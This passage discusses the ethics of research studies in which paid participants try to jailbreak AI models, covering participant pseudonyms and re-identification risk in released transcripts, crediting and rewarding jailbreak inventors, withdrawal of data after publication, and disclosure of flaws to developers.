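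Hong and colleagues gave each participant a random code and a made-up name such as "Wise Wolf", which kept real names out of the study's daily work. But if a code stays the same across a published dataset, a reader can collect everything one person typed, and a single revealing detail then links all of it to that person. Only researchers who study persistence need to link a person's attempts, so a team could remove the codes from the public version and keep them in a restricted one.

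Crediting participants can conflict with keeping them anonymous. In security research, people who report a flaw often expect public recognition, and a participant who invents a new jailbreak might reasonably want some. Another might be horrified to see their name next to a method for producing racist abuse. The team can let each participant choose to be credited by real name, by pseudonym or not at all. It should also decide beforehand who gets the reward if a company pays one for a jailbreak. It would look bad for the professor to keep the reward when the participant was paid perhaps $15 to invent the jailbreak.

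The right to withdraw data has little effect after a public release, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. A waiting period of a few weeks before publication gives participants time to change their minds. If somebody withdraws later, the researchers can remove the transcript from future versions and ask known users to delete it. Restricted access makes these requests much easier, since the team knows who has a copy.

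Warnings to developers are an exception to the right to withdraw, because a company that has begun to fix a flaw already knows about it. If a participant withdraws before the team sends the warning, the team should leave out the transcript but may still have to describe the flaw, since people outside the study could be at risk. The consent form should explain this.
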